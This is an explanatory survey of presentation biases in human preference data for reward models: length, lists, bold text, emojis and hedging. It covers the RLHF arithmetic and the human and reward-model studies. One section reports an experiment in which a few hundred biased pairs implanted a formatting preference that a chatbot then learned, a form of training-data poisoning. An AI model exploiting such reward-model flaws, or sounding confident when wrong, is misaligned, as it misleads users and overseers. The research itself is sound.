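# Presentation biases in the human preference data used to train reward models

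## What does a preference label record, and what counts as presentation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Each record is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The method became common because helpfulness and good tone are hard to express as a formula, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

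Annotators react to an answer's length, its lists, the confidence of its wording and its place on the screen as well as to its claims, but a preference label records only which answer they chose. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore learn to reward lists as well as accuracy. Measurements of this effect are hard to interpret without clear definitions of a preference label and of "presentation".

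### From the annotator's screen to the chatbot

In an invented example, a user asks, "My kettle is full of limescale. How do I clean it?" Answer A gives four steps in one sentence of prose: fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, leave it for an hour, and rinse it twice. Answer B gives the same steps as a numbered list under a bold heading.

The annotator reads both and marks a point on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early labelling interface had eight points, which ruled out ties. Suppose our annotator marks B as slightly better. Developers usually reduce the mark to a binary record before training, so B becomes "chosen", A becomes "rejected", and the record omits that the preference was slight. Even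 the original mark didn't include her reason. She may have found the list easier to follow, or she may have skimmed A. Lambert adds that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. If both answers recommended something useless, one of them would still be labelled "chosen".

When several people label the same pair, the developer has to combine their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this step as a separate design decision. A majority vote reduces a two-to-one split to a win for B, while passing on the percentage preserves the split.

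Next comes the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, set out the usual construction: the developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer and attaches a component that produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

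$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

Now suppose that answers with lists win 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs. (The percentage comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who counted it in existing training data, where the pairs were not otherwise equal.) Then $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.655$, and the implied gap in score is

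$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64.$$

A prose answer whose content is worth 1.0 more than its rival's would win about 73% of the time if the rival were also in prose. If the rival used a list instead, and the list's contribution simply added to the rest of the score, the lead would shrink to 0.36 and the win rate to about 59%.

Liu and colleagues also use a simplified case to show how a list gets such a weight. If the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The feature "has a numbered list" gets a weight to the extent that it helps predict the choices, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

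In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. The penalty is a coefficient $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At the exact optimum, the odds of the chatbot producing B over A are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to produce either kettle answer, then with $\tau = 1$ it ends up writing the list 65.5% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. With $\tau = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 600, and the list appears more than 99% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference in the labels can lead the chatbot to produce the preferred form almost every time.

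### Presentation and content

Content is what an answer claims, advises or does, including whether it is correct and complete. Presentation is any feature of the answer or its display that can change while the claims stay the same, such as padding, lists, tone or screen position. Our two kettle answers have the same content but differ in presentation. Swapping their positions on the screen would also change the presentation. If B also told the reader to boil a kettle of plain water and throw it away before making tea, that instruction would be content. An opening line about how frustrating limescale can be is padding.

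Presentation is often hard to separate from content in practice. A numbered list keeps the order of the steps visible to someone standing at the sink, so B may be the more useful answer even though it claims nothing new. Length is even harder to separate from content, because longer answers usually do say more. Lambert argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and he illustrates the typical effect of preference training with two models from the open Tülu 3 family, both asked to explain RLHF. The one with additional preference training gives similar information in a longer answer with more lists and headings. He also suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, which could be true whether or not the answers are more thorough.

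Researchers who try to vary presentation alone run into the same difficulty. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models can adapt to a given user's values and tastes, uses a language model to rewrite texts in a verbose and a concise version. Its instructions require both versions to preserve all the original ideas, but they also call for more examples, supporting details and background in the verbose one, which may well introduce new ideas. The concise version must omit "unnecessary qualifiers", which can make it sound more certain.

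Bharadwaj and colleagues print sample rewrites that differ in how much they change the content. Their list example numbers the three points in a sentence on the benefits of exercise and barely changes its meaning. Their length example starts from a similar sentence and adds the claims that the exercise should last at least thirty minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. A reader could reasonably prefer the longer version for those claims. So a measured effect of "length" deserves more suspicion than a measured effect of lists, at least until one has looked at the rewrites.

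Suppose the separation succeeds and annotators turn out to prefer the list purely as a list. Is that a bias? It depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and the kettle pair comes out differently under each:

- *Extension.* The annotators stand in for the system's designers. If the designers want correct steps and don't care about layout, a vote for B on account of its list is an error, and they may simply overrule it.
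- *Evidence.* The labels are evidence about some fact, for instance which answer would leave more people with a clean kettle. The pull of the list is then a bias unless lists really do help people to follow the steps.
- *Authority.* A representative group of people has some standing to decide how the system should behave. Their liking for lists is then a reason in itself, and there is no independent right answer for it to miss.

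A presentation effect is a bias only relative to a stated goal, and developers often don't state one. Coyne finds that technical reports justify their choices about annotators partially, implicitly or not at all. Some effects are easier to call biases than others, since it is hard to think of a goal that would justify preferring an answer because it appears on the left.

### Correlation in collected labels, and effects with content held fixed

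The 65.5% figure is for pairs in which only one answer had a list, and nobody assigned the lists at random. The stronger chatbots in such a collection may write both more lists and better answers, and a complete set of instructions calls for a list more often than a vague remark does. Annotators who ignored layout could therefore have produced the same percentage. The figure is a correlation, and the calculation above converted it into the value of a list by assuming that the pairs were otherwise equal.

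Measuring a feature's effect on raters' choices requires a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compare the two rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would mix the feature's effect with that of any other changes the model tends to make when it rewrites text. The skew is the share of pairs in which a rater picks the exaggerated version. A skew near 50% means that the feature has no average effect on the choice, although it may still attract some raters and repel others.

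Controlled pairs show which features influence annotators' choices. The correlation between a feature and preference in the collected labels also matters, because the reward model trains on those labels. If the better answers in the data tend to contain lists, the model can learn to reward lists even if no annotator cared about them. Evidence that annotators are indifferent to a feature therefore does not guarantee that the reward model will be.

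### Disagreement and inconsistency

A win rate of 65.5% can also come from two very different groups of annotators. In one, every annotator is inconsistent and picks the list with probability 0.655 each time. In the other, each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, so 65.5% always pick the list and the rest never do. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, both groups produce the same data and the same gap of 0.64.

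Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, describe a common source of the second pattern. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may give the same label every time, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. The researchers propose asking a better question in such cases, but would consider models that adapt to different users when annotators' values really differ. How to treat disagreement also depends on which of Coyne's roles annotators have. It is noise if they are imitating the designers, but if they represent a population, the labels should also capture the spread of opinion.

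The way a developer combines votes can exaggerate a preference as well as hide it. If three annotators vote independently and each picks the list with probability 0.655, the majority picks it about 72.5% of the time, and the implied gap grows from 0.64 to about 0.97.

An annotator's choices can also be consistent without having endorsement stability, which means that the person would keep a judgment after the case is shown differently, explained, or reconsidered. An annotator who is drawn to lists may choose B for its list format on Monday and again on Friday, but drop that choice once someone points out that A contains the same steps. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and they warn that people construct many preferences only when asked.

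### Where human labels still enter training

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, names RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the two main kinds of reinforcement learning used after pretraining. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some developers use only verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so the team never trained a reward model.

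Such checks don't exist for tone or for advice about a worried friend. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides tasks this way, using automatic verifiers where they exist and a reward model trained on preference pairs where they don't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* still explicitly lists "human-preference data" in the post-training set, and Google (2026) repeats the phrase in a July summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which would cover both human and AI labels.

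Nvidia gives more detail about its open models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its reward model on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, together with public votes from the Arena chatbot comparison site and some synthetic safety data. This reward model is generative, meaning it writes an assessment of both answers before scoring them, but much of its training signal still comes from human comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mix of data, adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

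Human labels can also reach a reward model indirectly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those preferences produced a larger "silver" set. The developers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver labels and used the gold ones to find its mistakes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) then used an existing Skywork reward model to train a chatbot, with a length penalty and no new human labels. If the original annotators preferred lists, that preference could reach the chatbot through two intermediate models.

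Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This is in tension with his warning that annotators' habits regarding length and formatting pass easily into the final model. He also reports that the leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that their mix of human and AI labels is unknown.

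## Do annotators choose longer or more formatted answers for that reason alone?

Chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, but the gap varies widely between datasets. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted words in several preference datasets. One contains 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put their own questions to two chatbots and pick the better answer.

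| Data | Who chose | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Members of the public | 191.6 words | 159.8 words | 20% |
| RLHFlow mixture | People and AI models | 167.3 words | 140.0 words | 19% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198.3 words | 175.5 words | 13% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325.4 words | 239.4 words | 36% |

Only the Arena row consists entirely of human choices. The RLHFlow mixture has 700,000 pairs from many sources. People labelled some of these, including HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early collection of human comparisons) and Nvidia's HelpSteer, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The mixture's 19% gap therefore can't be taken as the gap in HH-RLHF or HelpSteer. Arena voters aren't paid annotators with guidelines to follow, but their votes are used to train reward models, as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

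The length gap is much smaller in another set of human labels, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines. Chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. The medians, 739 and 716, differ by about 3%. The paper finds that longer answers are only slightly more likely to win, and concludes that length alone is not enough to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

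The length gap depends on which answers are paired, so it doesn't show that Arena voters care ten times as much about length. If both answers in every pair had the same number of words, the gap would be zero however much annotators liked long answers. Arena draws on more than 70 models, some terse and some wordy, so the answers in a pair can differ widely in length. Two samples from one model would usually differ less.

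### What else could produce the gap

Suppose annotators care only about whether an answer covers what the user needs. In half of all pairs, one answer makes a useful point that the other omits, and the point takes 64 words. Annotators choose the fuller answer in those pairs and ignore length in the rest. The chosen answers would then be 32 words longer on average than the rejected ones, which is the gap in the Arena votes. The half and the 64 words are invented, but the example shows that a 20% gap could arise even if annotators had no preference for length.

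An answer with a list is also often longer than the same material in prose, because it adds an introductory line, a label for each item and a closing remark. Suppose that 100 extra words add 0.3 to an answer's Bradley–Terry score, that lists add nothing, and that answers with lists are 100 words longer than answers without. The answer with the list would still win $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%, of the pairs in which only one answer had a list.

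A researcher can separate the effect of lists from the effect of length by adding length to the regression, which amounts to comparing answers with and without lists at equal length. But the coefficient on length still doesn't measure a bias, because it includes the effect of any useful information that the researcher failed to measure. Testing whether people prefer length alone requires changing the word count while keeping the information fixed. A study that does this can still leave open whether people prefer more information, which requires changing what the words convey while keeping the word count fixed, and the reverse is also true.

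### Human experiments on length

An early attempt to measure people's preference for length found almost none. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly tested language models as judges, but they also ran a study with crowd workers. For each of 25 questions, three workers judged 15 pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The human length score was 0.52, where 0.5 is an even split between longer and shorter answers. GPT-4 scored 0.56 and ChatGPT 0.63.

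The human score of 0.52 is weaker evidence that workers were indifferent to length than it looks. The researchers calculated how often workers preferred the longer answer and how often the shorter one, then reported the larger share. The score therefore can't fall below 0.5, and 0.52 could just as well mean a slight preference for *shorter* answers. If all 2,250 judgments had been independent coin flips, the larger share would have averaged about 0.51.

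The task also gave length little chance to affect workers' choices. Workers saw a reference answer and judged which chatbot answer better fitted it and the question. When the question was whether basil could cause a vitamin D overdose, they could check the facts against the reference. Someone without a reference might take a long answer as a sign of knowledge. The study did not hold content fixed either. It randomly paired answers from different 2023 models, so a preference for length could have gone undetected if the longer answers happened to be worse.

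A more recent experiment properly separates information from word count, although it uses image descriptions instead of chatbot answers. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) took short captions that people had written for photographs and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions. One version padded a caption without adding information. The other combined the details from all five human captions of the same picture. For a photo of three girls playing a video game, the padded version described the same scene in more words, while the detailed one added that the girls were young, sat side by side and were using a Nintendo Wii.

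Thirty participants each saw pictures with two descriptions and chose the one they preferred. When padded and detailed descriptions were matched for length, participants clearly favoured the detailed ones. Detail multiplied the odds of being chosen by about four (an estimated difference of 1.40 on the log-odds scale). The effect remained significant when the researchers also controlled for word frequency and readability.

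So people preferred the more informative caption when word count didn't distinguish the two. This doesn't quite show that they would ignore word count if both captions were equally informative. A direct test would compare an original caption with its own padded version, but the main tests compared each of these with the detailed version. Participants could also check a caption against the picture at a glance, whereas an annotator reading four paragraphs about contract law has no such check and may have to guess how much substance they contain.

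The same study suggests why annotators might guess wrongly. Kapur and colleagues measured how well each caption singled out its photo from 4,999 others, using a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Among captions written by people, longer ones were more specific. Among the padded captions and those GPT-4o-mini wrote directly from the image, longer ones were not more specific, and among the combined captions they were slightly less so. Model-written text would therefore mislead someone who had learned from human writing that longer text usually contains more detail. The experiment did not test whether annotators make this mistake, but this explanation seems at least as plausible as a taste for padding.

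Some older evidence also suggests that evaluators penalize brevity too heavily. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Some penalty for brevity may be reasonable, because an answer that is too short may well leave out something the user needs. Ranking it below an answer with false claims is harder to defend if the labels are meant to reward accuracy. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues don't say how often this happened or separate the human evaluators from the models.

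In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. Their choices matched the intended order in about 67% of judgments, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with it. These results are encouraging about expert comparisons in general, but they are weaker evidence about whether length influences experts. If the better documents were also longer, a lawyer who always picked the longer one would have recovered the same order. The researchers also note, in reviewing earlier work, that raters can agree with one another because they respond to the same surface cues.

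The human evidence therefore gives good reason to think that people value information, but little reason to think they value padding for its own sake. It doesn't rule out that annotators use length as a quick guide to quality when answers are hard to check. When the longer answer isn't better, this shortcut would produce the same labels as a preference for length itself.

### Human votes on lists, bold text, links and emojis

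Zhang and colleagues provide the widest set of counts for formatting. They calculated what share of the preferred answers and what share of the rejected answers in the Arena votes contained a given format. They did the same for exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure, I can help with that".

These shares aren't win rates. If 39% of preferred answers have a list, that includes pairs in which the losing answer had one too. The relevant quantity is how often the list wins when only one answer has it. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the shares among preferred and rejected answers, and $b$ for the share of pairs in which both answers have the format. Then

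$$\text{win rate} = \frac{p_w - b}{p_w + p_l - 2b}.$$

The published shares don't give $b$, but when $p_w$ is larger than $p_l$, the win rate is lowest at $b = 0$. The last column of the table shows this minimum, calculated here from the shares.

| Format | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Minimum win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 62.6% |
| List | 38.84% | 31.67% | 55.1% |
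| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 54.1% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% | 15.77% | 54.0% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30% | 6.45% | 53.1% |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 52.6% |

The true win rate for answers with lists could be well above the minimum. If both answers had a list in 24% of pairs, the win rate would be about 66%, close to the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted in existing training data. Bold text is much rarer than lists but has the strongest association with winning.

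Zhang and colleagues conclude that people prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone but, unlike GPT-4, don't favor emojis or links. The data are too sparse to support the conclusion about emojis and links. Emojis are about 18% more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, not far from the 23% for lists, but they are so rare that the difference amounts to about 55 answers in nearly 50,000 comparisons. For links, the difference is about 60 answers. Differences that small could be largely due to chance, so the votes don't show whether people like these formats or are indifferent to them.

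Like the 65.5% figure, the counts for bold text and lists are correlations, so they don't show that any voter chose an answer because of its formatting. The better chatbots may simply have used more formatting. The preferred answers were also 20% longer, and the counts for each format don't adjust for length. The counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues address whether formatting itself affects the choice, and a later section compares the human and reward-model results.

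### The same formats with GPT-4 and reward models as judges

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting with the text held fixed, but they used models instead of human annotators as judges. For each format, they made 200 pairs by collecting chatbot answers that used the format and removing it to create a second version. They then asked each judge to choose between the two versions. If a judge had no preference, the formatted version would have a win rate of 50%, with ties counted as half a win.

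| Judge | Bold text | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| OffsetBias, a retrained version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

All four judges favour bold text, but nearly all their other preferences differ. FsfairX gives lower scores to answers with emojis. This matches its training data, the RLHFlow mixture, in which emojis appear in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. OffsetBias is an attempt to remove several other biases from FsfairX. It favours bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but favours lists more strongly.

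The percentages aren't directly comparable with human ones. A reward model that produces a single score almost never ties, so if bold text added 0.01 to every answer's score, bold would win 100% of the time. A person with an equally faint preference would choose the plain version nearly half the time. A win rate of 95.5% therefore shows that FsfairX favours bold text consistently, and leaves open by how much. GPT-4 could declare ties, and Zhang and colleagues' breakdown shows that for lists it did so in 53% of pairs, preferred the list in 44.5% and preferred the plain version in 2.5%. (Counting ties as half gives 71%, not the 75.75% in the main results.)

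The researchers suggest that detailed scoring criteria may weaken these effects. GPT-4 favoured bold text much less when it labelled UltraFeedback, where it scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, than when it made overall judgments in AlpacaEval. But lists appear in 34.5% of preferred UltraFeedback answers and 27.9% of rejected ones, almost the same ratio as in the human votes in Arena. Detailed criteria can also have a drawback for human annotators. When the attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study scored documents against a rubric instead of comparing them, the average correlation with the intended quality order fell from 0.91 to 0.15.

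A small number of biased labels can make a reward model favor formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing those that contained the formats being studied. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was always labeled "chosen", and trained a reward model on the combined data. Without any added pairs, the model picked the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, and to 77.5% at 0.70%, or about 500 pairs. Doubling that number raised it only to 79.5%.

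The model favoured bold text 57.5% of the time even after the filtering, 66% when biased pairs made up 0.35% of the data, and 88% when they made up 0.70%. Each figure is based on 200 test pairs, so it has a margin of error of several percentage points, but an increase of 20 or 30 points is far larger than that.

This experiment used no human judgments. GPT-4 labelled the base data, and the researchers marked the formatted answer as the winner in every pair they added. Those pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the answers differed only in format and the labels were consistent. In ordinary data, answers also differ in content and annotators disagree, so a dataset in which 1% of the labels favour lists won't necessarily produce a reward model that favours them. But a developer can't dismiss a format effect just because few of the pairs show it.

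The bias also carried over to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both implanted biases to train a chatbot that had so far learned only from example answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The pairs were the chatbot's own answers, ranked by the reward model. Before this training, 27% of the chatbot's answers had a list and fewer than 1% had bold text. One pass of DPO raised the shares to 45% and 4%. Three rounds, each with fresh answers from the updated chatbot, raised them to 56% and 27%.

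Repeated rounds have this effect because each round gives the reward model new, more heavily formatted answers to choose from. The implanted preference causes only part of the increase. When the researchers sampled several answers from another chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, lists and bold text became more common even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. The training also raised the chatbot's win rate on a length-adjusted benchmark from 10% to 33%, so the added formatting didn't make its answers worse overall.

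### When the user needs a long answer or a list

Annotators may often be right to prefer the longer or more structured answer, in which case the preference is not a bias. Someone comparing three insurance policies may want a table, and a vague medical question can need several paragraphs because the right advice depends on details the user left out. If labels are evidence of what helps people, it would be a mistake to ignore such differences.

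In the conversations behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one. Participants who asked for brevity more often, relative to requests for detail, gave length less weight when rating *other* conversations. A shift of one standard deviation toward asking for brevity went with 0.78 fewer rating points per standard deviation of length. The relation also held when the analysis counted only requests from conversations before the rated one.

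Participants' ratings followed their requests from one conversation to another, which is good evidence that part of the weight on length reflects something people want. There would be little reason for this pattern if length alone had swayed them. Once the analysis included these requests, participants' stated general priorities added no detectable information about the length weight. What an annotator says she values in general may therefore be a poor guide to whether she wants a long answer.

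At least 69% of participants made neither kind of request, and the figures can't explain why those participants liked long answers, if they did. A request for more detail is a request for content, so it isn't evidence that people want padding, though a person who often asks for detail may still mistake padding for it.

Extra length or formatting is harder to justify for some prompts than for others. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for a news headline to be put into one of several categories. The winning answer gives the category and then repeats the headline, which the user had just typed, while the losing answer gives only the category. In another example, the user asks for five countries beginning with S, and a numbered list beats a comma-separated line. The list is harmless, but it is hard to see what need it serves. Both examples come from a benchmark judged by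 GPT-4, so they illustrate the kind of choice that needs explaining but don't show that people make it.

A longer answer is not necessarily more informative. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its image descriptions became shorter but slightly more specific. A fixed limit of 200 characters produced less specific descriptions than the request for concision did, even at the same length. Users who ask for detail and users who ask for brevity may both be better served by a chatbot that chooses its details well. These results are also a reason for caution about simply removing the effect of length from a reward model, which can remove useful information along with the padding. A later section discusses this problem.

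The defence largely undermines the raw length gaps and the Arena format counts as evidence of bias, since sensible annotators could have produced both. It is much weaker against Wu and Aji's result, to the extent that the evaluators who ranked false answers above short ones were human, because a user who needs a long answer still needs a correct one. It doesn't apply to the experiment with implanted preferences, where the researchers awarded the win to the formatted answer whatever the prompt called for.

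Even reasonable labels can lead a reward model to favor lists where annotators don't care about them. Suppose that a list helps on half of all prompts, where it is worth 1.0 in score, and that annotators are indifferent on the other half. Lists would win 73% of otherwise equal pairs on the first kind of prompt and 50% on the second, or about 62% overall. A reward model that distinguished the two kinds of prompt could fit both values. One that used a single value for lists would assign them about 0.47 on every prompt, including questions that need a one-line answer. With the weak penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ from the earlier kettle example, a chatbot that had used lists for half of those questions would end up using them for about 99%, even though annotators had no preference for lists there.

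## Do annotators mark down answers that express uncertainty?

A hedge such as "I think" or "possibly" is harder to classify as presentation than a numbered list is, because it also carries information about how likely the claim is to be true. "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" give the same answer, but a reader who trusts the hedge will look the second one up. If annotators reject hedged answers whether or not the doubt is justified, training on their labels will tend to produce a chatbot that sounds sure when it is wrong.

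Annotators could push a chatbot towards confidence in two ways. If they prefer plain statements to hedged ones, the chatbot would learn to drop hedges. If they prefer answers with strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain") to plain statements, it would also learn to add claims of certainty. Three studies with human annotators are relevant, and their results seem to conflict.

### Answers written to sound sure or unsure

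Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers by adding hidden instructions to the chatbots' prompts. The instructions were to sound cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the chatbot didn't know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use simpler language; or to use more complex language. For a baseline, the chatbots answered without any of these instructions. Five chatbots wrote a total of 1,500 answers to how-to questions and requests for product descriptions and news summaries.

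One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. A second group checked the answers for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
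|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers in every condition, and the shortfall grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The shortfall also grew for inconsistency, when an answer misrepresents something in the request, from 6 points for cautious answers to nearly 17 for assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

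The percentages in the researchers' own column are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and a difference of that size could be partly due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

The paper's method of combining votes may also exaggerate the effect. In an earlier experiment, four crowdworkers checked each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. Suppose the second experiment used the same rule, and each worker spots an error 30% of the time in a cautious answer and 10% of the time in an assertive one. The combined vote would then catch about 22% of the errors in cautious answers and 3% of those in assertive ones. This would turn a threefold difference in individual detection rates into a nearly eightfold one, without changing its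 direction.

In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the chatbot had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Workers still reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have let their overall impression of an answer affect how they judged each of its qualities. A confident tone could influence judgments about facts in the same way, by improving that overall impression.

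### What the correlation with quality leaves open

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, so each statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Because different people gave the two ratings, the correlation can't just reflect individual workers who gave high marks for everything. But it doesn't show that a confident tone raised the quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may instead strike people as more assertive. This is quite likely, since they asked the third group how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a clear recipe with exact quantities is more persuasive than a muddled one, whatever its tone.

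The researchers assigned the hidden instructions, so comparing conditions gives better evidence about direction. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, which suggests a weak liking for certainty. The cautious instruction produced the lowest scores of all, but it changed much more than the tone, so those scores may not reflect a strong dislike of hedges.

One of the paper's examples is a request for a sloe gin recipe. Without a hidden instruction, a chatbot called Command 52B lists gin, sloes, sugar and spices and explains what to do with them. With the cautious instruction, it says it doesn't know much about sloe gin, describes how to make ordinary gin, and suggests a recipe website. Someone who wanted to make sloe gin would prefer the first answer even if they didn't mind hedging.

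Outright refusals rose from 3.5% of answers at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction. If a refusal scored two points lower than other answers, the extra refusals alone would lower the average score by about 0.4 on the five-point scale. In the paper's first experiment, refusal lowered quality scores more than any other error did, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers left refusals out of the error rates in the table above, and found that including them didn't significantly change the conclusions. They don't mention leaving them out when calculating the correlation of 0.68.

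The cautious answers that did attempt the task tended to be shorter. The researchers suggest that these answers had fewer factual errors because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Their length could also explain some of the low quality scores, since Hosking and colleagues report in an appendix that workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. As with the raw length gaps in the previous section, this preference could be for the information in longer answers rather than for length itself.

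The appendix also has a result about question order. Workers who checked for errors also gave an overall quality score, and their scores tracked the reported errors more closely than did the scores of workers who rated only quality. The researchers call this priming, meaning that a checklist makes people give more weight to the items on it. Priming is plausible, but something simpler also contributes to the pattern. A worker who believes she has found an error will lower her own score, while a worker in the other group may never have noticed it. Isolating priming would require comparing the two groups' scores against errors that neither group reported, such as those the researchers found.

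Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained chatbots. At the same quality score, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Command 52B, which its developer fine-tuned on preference scores by another method. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the two chatbots differ in many other ways, but it does show that an answer can earn a good score without sounding especially assertive.

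### Hedges in chosen and rejected texts

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four existing public preference datasets for expressions of confidence, using a list of 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges compiled from chatbot answers. The datasets include Anthropic's early HH-RLHF comparisons and two collections from OpenAI, one of which concerns summaries. They treat all the labels as human, although the name of the fourth dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, raises some doubt about whether people labelled it.

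| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Texts with a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners and hedges were both more common in rejected texts, and both differences were statistically significant. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of text directly, plain texts won 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

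These gaps are small. If a 9% difference means that plain texts win 54.5% of the time and hedged texts 45.5%, the score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.18. The gap for lists, based on the 65.5% win rate in the first section, was 0.64.

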